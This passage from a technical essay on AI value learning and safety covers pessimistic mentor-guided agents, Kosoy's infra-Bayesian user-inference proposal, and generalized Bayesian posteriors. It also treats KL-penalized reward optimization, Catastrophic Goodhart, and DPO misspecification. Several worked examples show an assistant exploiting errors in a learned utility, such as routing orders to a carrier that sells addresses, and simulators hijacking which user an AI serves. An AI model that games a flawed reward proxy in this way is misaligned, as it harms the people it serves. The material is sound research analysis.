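In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened and that a computer could recognize, within stated limits on time and memory, from the agent's record. The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least

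1 − (1 − s) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model. To see what c is, imagine a copy of the true model in which everything is the same until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, no evidence can tell the two apart, so the copy keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If s is high enough, the copy always stays among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks something else or asks the mentor.

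The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even know that it is bad. If no one has ever ordered from the carrier that sells addresses, a sufficiently pessimistic assistant probably won't be the first. But the required pessimism can be very high. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, s must be above 0.9999995 to keep the risk below 5 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over.

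The protection doesn't cover a harm that has already happened once, or one that leaves no trace in the agent's record. For example, if a carrier the customer has always used starts secretly selling addresses, the next order looks the same in the assistant's record as all the earlier ones.

Worst-case reasoning can also fail to prevent gradual harms. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads pays more. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99 percent sure that the choices are not those of a fair coin. E would probably never happen if the mentor acted alone, but it is certain to happen with the agent. The theorem still holds because the mentor will usually make the choice that completes E.

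These results assume that the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy are both in the agent's classes, and that the agent observes its rewards, which are assumed never to fall to zero. Cohen and Hutter call the first assumption innocuous if the class contains every world-model that a computer could approximate, but nobody could run an agent with such a class, so the problem of realizability remains.

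However, the safety result may depend less than the performance result on the class containing a true model. A doomed copy fits the record exactly as well as the model it was copied from, even if that model is false. Some of the copies should therefore stay in the set, as long as the prior doesn't penalize them too heavily. A false model of the world could then make the agent perform badly without making it reckless. The class must still be able to represent the event, because otherwise it can't contain the copies.

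### The same caution from one prior

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar behaviour from an agent that maximizes ordinary expected value. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from something new and a great deal to lose. Suppose its usual behaviour is worth 0.8, a new scheme promises 0.9, and L is 1,000. The agent will reject the scheme if it sees more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scheme leads to permanent rewards of −1,000.

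The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times that become rarer. The mentor has to know something safe to do but doesn't have to recognize every danger. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no sufficiently simple event happens for the first time because of the agent's own optimizing. They also prove that the agent does about as well as the best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps, whereas Cohen and Hutter had no such rate.

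Guarding against larger losses weakens the performance guarantee. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall over T steps includes the term 6 × (L + 1)² × T^(2/3). This term alone exceeds the largest possible total for the first 380 million steps when L is 10, and for about 2 × 10^20 steps when L is 1,000. The proof again assumes that the prior gives the true environment some weight.

### Inferring the utility from the person

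Kosoy's own proposal doesn't plan for the worst utility function. Physicalist Superimitation, an extension of infra-Bayesianism, would consider every utility function that a computer could calculate and infer the right one from the person. She first called it PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. In the simplest version, the AI does the following:

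1. For each hypothesis about the universe, it works out which programs are running and which of those programs are agents.
2. It identifies the user among those agents, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one.
3. It infers the user's utility function.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, counting in each one the utility of that hypothesis's user.

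The first step relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses describe the whole universe instead of the agent's own actions and observations. Roughly, a program is running if the history of the universe depends on its output. For example, when somebody works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, that calculation is running, because a different answer would have changed what happened. The theory also treats people as programs, and a utility function can depend on any running program, whether or not the AI observes it.

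PreDCA looked for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. It then needed a classifier to separate people from other precursors. The 2023 version instead uses cause and effect to identify the person whose utility the AI should infer. The AI starts up in a room with one person, who can see everything it outputs and whose behaviour it can largely see. Nobody else has such a close two-way connection with it. The AI infers her utility only from the person she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants.

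The AI decides whether a program is an agent, and what its goal is, by looking for a utility function that the program pursues well and that takes few bits to describe. This excludes the explanation that a person wants to do exactly what she does, since describing that goal takes about as long as describing all her behaviour. Kosoy's requirement of both competence and simplicity avoids the empty explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found, but it is an assumption about people, just as a positive beta is. Kosoy acknowledges that the inference becomes exact only for a perfect agent, whom no assistant could improve on. For anyone else, errors in the inferred utility could cancel the benefit of the AI's greater ability.

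Kosoy calls the proposal informal, and most of the important steps are still conjectures. She conjectured that any two utility functions that make the same policy optimal must be nearly equivalent, but later marked this as false as stated, though another version may be true. Another conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. She needs this to argue that the AI won't come to believe something its user would reject. The argument also requires people to be physicalist agents, and she says it is unclear whether they are.

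The scale problem returns in the last step, because the AI adds up utilities that belong to different hypothetical users. Kosoy suggests having these users bargain instead, using a method by John Nash that doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility. But if they fail to agree, the fallback is the policy from the simple version, which does depend on scale.

If the inferred utility function leaves out privacy, worst-case reasoning won't add it. The AI plans for the worst-case universe, but within each hypothesis it uses a single utility function. According to Kosoy, another weakness is that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to the user only as far as that utility function requires.

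### Users inside a simulation

A critic of the proposal worried that it could pick the wrong user. Under some hypotheses about the universe, the AI is inside a simulation. The simulators could make the simulation match everything the AI has seen, while adjusting tiny details so that they have a closer connection with the AI than the human does, and the AI would then serve them.

Kosoy answered that anyone whose connection is close enough counts as a user, not just the closest. If the simulators qualify along with the human, the AI finds two users and discards the hypothesis. The critic asked whether the simulators could push the human outside the limit. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to reproduce what the AI sees, including the human's reactions to it, or the evidence will rule the simulation out. Small delays in places the AI can't observe would not disqualify the human.

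She was more worried about a rough simulation of the human that is good enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The simulators could then be the only users left. She suggested that the theory might need to cover rough copies of agents as well.

The critic also doubted that any procedure could screen out so many possible attacks. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where protocols can resist a vast range of them as long as the protocols' assumptions hold. That is a fair answer to the claim that safety is impossible. But cryptographers have precise definitions and proofs that rest on well-studied conjectures, while Kosoy has so far only said that she hopes to turn these arguments into a theorem.

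### Wishes about what should not happen

The original physicalist theory also limited which values an AI could act on. If a hypothesis allowed certain programs to be running, it also had to allow more programs to be running, up to all possible programs. Kosoy called this the monotonicity principle. Suppose the customer wants no company to run a program that builds a profile of her from her orders. In the worst case, that program is running whatever the assistant does, so the assistant has no reason to prevent it. The assistant could act on her wish for some programs to run, but it would ignore her wish for others not to run, and a wish for privacy is largely of that second kind.

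In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the post that introduced the theory, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". In 2023 she hoped the restriction might do little damage in practice, since the AI would have no strong reason to run the unwanted programs itself. That wouldn't help the customer, who is concerned about the programs other companies run.

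*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the restriction with a new definition, whose mathematics is by Kosoy. The definition starts from the possibilities that are consistent with a description of the physical world and have as few programs running as possible, rather than keeping every consistent possibility. A hypothesis can now include the claim that a program is not running, so the AI can prefer plans that keep that program from running.

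Under the new definition, learning more about the physical world can add possibilities about which programs are running, when it should only remove them. Although the theory is built on caution, an agent in Ogren's example that knows nothing about physics or computation confidently concludes that the two have no connection, and therefore that no program is running.

Ogren considers the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has yet defined a form of regret that physicalist agents can learn to keep low, so there are no regret bounds for these agents.

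## Can a loss-based posterior learn values better than a Bayesian one?

Unlike Kosoy's physicalist agents, generalized updating already has error bounds that hold even when every hypothesis is false. It also seems well suited to learning from people. A designer can score a candidate utility function by how often it disagrees with a person's choices, without modelling how people choose. The designer can also choose a loss that a few unusual choices can't dominate, and lower the learning rate η so that the learner doesn't become certain too soon.

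### The deliveries at a lower learning rate

The delivery assistant watched a customer pick the cheap carrier 60 times and the fast one 40 times, although she only ever cared about privacy. With beta fixed at 1, Bayes' rule gave odds of e^20 for "wants cheapness" over "wants speed". Suppose the assistant instead gives a hypothesis a loss of 1 each time the customer turns down the carrier it favours. The total loss is then 40 for cheapness and 60 for speed. With η at 0.1, the odds are

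e^(0.1 × (60 − 40)) = e^2, or about 7 to 1.

This is a far more sensible response to 100 ambiguous choices. But odds of 7 to 1 still put 88 percent of the weight on cheapness, which is enough for the assistant to choose the cheap plan over a compromise. The assistant is also no easier to correct, because the lower η weakens the customer's objections as much as it weakened her choices. If each objection adds 1 to the loss for cheapness, she still needs 20 to bring the odds back to even.

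The assistant also hasn't really avoided a model of choice. A Bayesian who set beta to 0.1 would get the same odds as the assistant from any record of these two carriers. That Bayesian believes the customer picks her preferred carrier only 52.5 percent of the time. McAlinn and Takanashi's theorem allows a Bayesian reading here because exp(−η × loss), summed over the two carriers, has the same total under both hypotheses.

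With more data, the posterior becomes falsely certain again. After 10,000 choices in the same proportions, the odds are e^(0.1 × 2,000), or e^200. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes a general result of this kind. If the likelihood is raised to a power η that stays bounded as the data grow, the posterior's forecasts approach those of the maximum likelihood fit.

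The designer could shrink η as the choices accumulate. If η is 10/n after n choices, the odds stay at e^2 for as long as the 60/40 split lasts. But the assistant would also never become much surer of a true hypothesis. If the customer really wanted cheapness and chose it 73 percent of the time, the odds would level off at about 100 to 1. Those odds may be good enough for a delivery service, and the shrinking rate does protect against false certainty.

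But no learning rate can give any weight to privacy, because the prior leaves it out. If the designer had listed "wants privacy" with a prior weight of one thousandth, lowering the learning rate η from 1 to 0.1 would have increased the number of typical deliveries needed to discover it from about 16 to about 155.

### Slips and sacrifices

A more distinctive advantage of a loss-based posterior is that it can limit the influence of odd choices. Suppose the assistant compares two hypotheses about price. Under one, the customer's utility falls by 1 for every dollar she pays, and under the other she picks at random. With beta at 1, each choice that saves her a dollar raises the log odds of the first hypothesis by 0.38. If she then pays $30 extra on a single order, the log odds fall by 29.3, which cancels 77 of her cheap choices. If she only pressed the wrong button, the assistant has lost months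 of good evidence. Under the density power divergence loss, with α at 0.5 and η at 1, the same order cancels only about six cheap choices.

But the customer may have paid $30 on purpose, to keep a medical purchase away from a carrier that sells its records. Her order would then be the best evidence in the record that she cares about something other than price, and the robust loss would have reduced its influence. People reveal what matters to them partly through rare and expensive choices, and a simple model of their values assigns those choices the lowest probability.

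So the designer has to decide which surprising choices are mistakes, but that depends on what the customer values, which the assistant was supposed to learn.

### Choosing a loss for values

A commuter who wants to estimate her median delay knows which loss to use before she sees any data, because a theorem shows that the median minimizes expected absolute loss. Luo and colleagues warn that a loss-based posterior is in general "of little practical use" unless the quantity that minimizes the expected loss is meaningful. Nobody has an equivalent theorem for learning a person's values, because the loss that her true utility function minimizes depends on how her values produce her feedback.

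Now suppose the customer wants fast delivery, and the order page preselected the cheap carrier on 70 of the 100 orders. She kept it on 60 of them and changed it on 10. On the other 30 orders, the page preselected nothing, and she picked the fast carrier every time.

| What the loss counts | Loss for cheapness | Loss for speed | Odds with η at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 40 | 60 | 7 to 1 for cheapness |
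| Only orders where she picked a carrier herself | 40 | 0 | 55 to 1 for speed |

The second loss is right if she doesn't notice the preselected carrier, and wrong if she keeps it because she is happy with it. Testing the two losses on future orders wouldn't show which is right. On the same page, "wants cheapness" would correctly predict 60 percent of her orders and "wants speed" only 40 percent, so a designer who chose by predictive accuracy would pick the loss that learns her clicking habits. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with planners and rewards, but here it arises in the choice of loss.

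A Bayesian makes the same decision when writing down a likelihood, so having to make it isn't an objection to generalized updating in particular. The loss may make the decision easier to discuss, since a designer can ask the customer whether an order she didn't edit should count. But her answer is also feedback, and the designer has to decide how much to trust it.

### Accurate on old orders, wrong on new ones

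Even with a well-chosen loss, a learner can predict feedback accurately and still be a poor guide to action. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. An agent that acts on what it has learned changes that distribution, because it looks for options with unusually high predicted utility, and some of these score highly only because the prediction is wrong.

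Suppose an older system spread its orders evenly over 1,000 carriers. For the customer, 100 of them are worth 1, 899 are worth 0, and the last, which sells customers' addresses, is worth −1. A learned utility function scores the other 999 carriers correctly but gives this one a 10. On orders distributed like the old ones, it is wrong one time in a thousand, so a correct bound on its error rate could be reassuringly low. But an assistant that maximizes the learned utility will send every order to the carrier that sells addresses.

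Developers of language models usually guard against this by penalizing the new system for moving away from the old one. The new system maximizes

average learned reward − KL(new, old) / η

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible system under this penalty gives each output a probability of

old probability × exp(η × learned reward), rescaled to sum to 1.

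This is a generalized posterior in which the old system is the prior and the loss is the negative of the learned reward. (Korbak and his co-authors write β for 1/η.) Earlier work that treats control as inference had already used this mathematics, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take many steps.

For the 1,000 carriers, the formula gives these results.

| η | Orders to the carrier that sells addresses | Average learned utility | Average true utility |
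|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (older system) | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 95% | 9.51 | −0.94 |

The customer is slightly better off with a small η but much worse off with a larger one. The designer can't see this from the learned utility, which improves with each row of the table.

The posterior in this result is over outputs, not reward functions. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and acknowledge that it is only ever a proxy. They argue for the penalty because, without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, so a language model would lose its variety even if the reward were perfect. That is a good reason for the penalty, but it has nothing to do with learning values. It is also uncertain how much the penalty helps in practice when the reward is wrong. *Conditioning Predictive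 Models* (2023) reports a finding that an explicit KL penalty yields more learned reward at the same distance from the old system, but no more true reward.

### When a small KL divergence allows a large error

In the carrier example, a strong enough penalty keeps the damage small because the mistaken score is only 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors have no such limit. It writes the learned reward as the true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

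Suppose the chance that the old system's output has an error above t is 1/t². A new system could raise that chance to 5/t and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least about 5 to the average learned reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the old system is about 0.04 when t is 1,000 and less than 0.0001 when t is a million. Kwa and his co-authors prove that such a system can reach any average learned reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true utility is light-tailed, the customer ends up no better off than under the old system.

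They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true utility without bound. To see whether rewards are light-tailed in practice, they scored 30,000 random strings of text with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text, but a system that used the best example 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

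Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. There is good reason to expect it to fail when the utility function is missing a value. If carriers can charge less because they sell addresses, a utility function that omits privacy will make its largest errors on the options that harm the customer most. The error in the carrier example never exceeds 11, but it still does harm because of which options it affects.

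A generalized posterior over utility functions could supply the candidates for a pessimistic reward model. A lower η would keep more candidates under consideration, but this wouldn't help with a value that all of them omit.

### What researchers have tested

No published experiment seems to have compared a generalized posterior over reward functions with a Bayesian one on human preference data when the true reward is outside the hypothesis class. The nearest work either assumes that the true reward is in the class or changes something other than the learning rate.

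Several experiments concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of answers without fitting a separate reward model. An answer's implied reward depends on how much more probable training has made it. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) replaced DPO's log loss with a robust one based on the density power divergence. They proved that the influence of a wrongly labelled comparison falls to zero as the comparison becomes more surprising. DPO and the four variants they examined lack this property.

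In the main test, a small language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The training data was 10,000 comparisons, with between 10 and 40 percent of the labels reversed. The robust loss gave the highest average reward at every level of reversal. With 40 percent reversed and the default setting, the method's estimate of the share of wrong labels was 24 percent, and 93 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong. In tests on two larger models, again with 40 percent reversed, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the models trained with the robust loss to the data set's chosen answers 63 and 65 percent of the time. The figures for ordinary DPO were 58 and 60 percent.

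These are good results for careless labels. But the theory assumes that the model can reproduce the correctly labelled data exactly, so the true reward is inside the class. The method also produces a single estimate rather than a posterior. On a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, it estimated that about 25 percent of the labels were bad. Among the flagged examples, Fujisawa and colleagues found many prompts that a model ought to refuse, where both answers gave the information anyway. Those labels may well be noise, but they could also record a distinction that mattered to the raters and that the model could not express. For the delivery assistant, the 40 fast orders would look like reversed labels, and deleting them would remove the only sign that something besides price mattered.

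Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what happens when the true reward is outside the class. Even with unlimited, correctly labelled data, DPO settles on the implied reward with the smallest KL divergence, weighted by how often the data contain each comparison. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the old system picks each a third of the time. The new system has one adjustable number, and changing it makes one of the first two answers likelier and the other less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO correctly learns that people prefer the first and makes it likelier. This makes the second answer, which is the best of the three, less likely, and the average true reward falls below the old system's. If most comparisons had been between the first two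 answers, DPO would have made the second likelier and raised the average.

Multiplying the loss by a learning rate doesn't move its minimum, so a generalized posterior with a fixed η would settle on the same bad answer. Gopalan and colleagues instead enlarge the class by adding a variable for each answer in the data, which lets the implied rewards vary in ways the language model can't produce by itself. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1-8B on general preference data and gave it exam questions from other fields. It answered 25 percent correctly before training, 27 percent after DPO and 39 percent with the extra variables. Exam questions have known answers, however, so this doesn't show that the method would find a value nobody had thought of.

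Other preference learners try to infer how noisy people are. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses an ordinary Bayesian posterior over both the weight a person gives to each of several listed rewards and a temperature that plays the role of 1/beta. It is guaranteed to find the person's true weights only if the Bradley–Terry model is right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested noisier simulated labels in a small grid world. Raising the temperature by a tenth made no difference, but doubling it made the results worse. Doubling the temperature turns a labeller who is right 90 percent of the time into one who is right 75 percent of the time.

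Evidence from outside preference learning is mixed on whether a lower η is safer for an agent that acts. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) studies a program that searches for the best setting of a system while learning a model of it. A lower η widened the model's uncertainty and made the program explore more. In one set of six tests, the program always found a better setting with an η of 0.1 than with Bayes' rule, though usually only slightly better. With an η of 0.5, it did worse than with Bayes' rule in five of the six. By contrast, *Priors Matter* (2025) found that Bayesian agents learning the value of their actions by trial and error did better with posteriors more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes, even on a task designed to require exploration.

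The closest test with a missing objective used a Bayesian method. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) presents an early version of Bobu and colleagues' method, in which a robot arm learns little from a push that its objectives can't explain. In effect, each correction gets its own learning rate. In a study where people physically corrected the robot, this reduced unintended changes to its objective, but the robot still couldn't learn an objective it couldn't represent.
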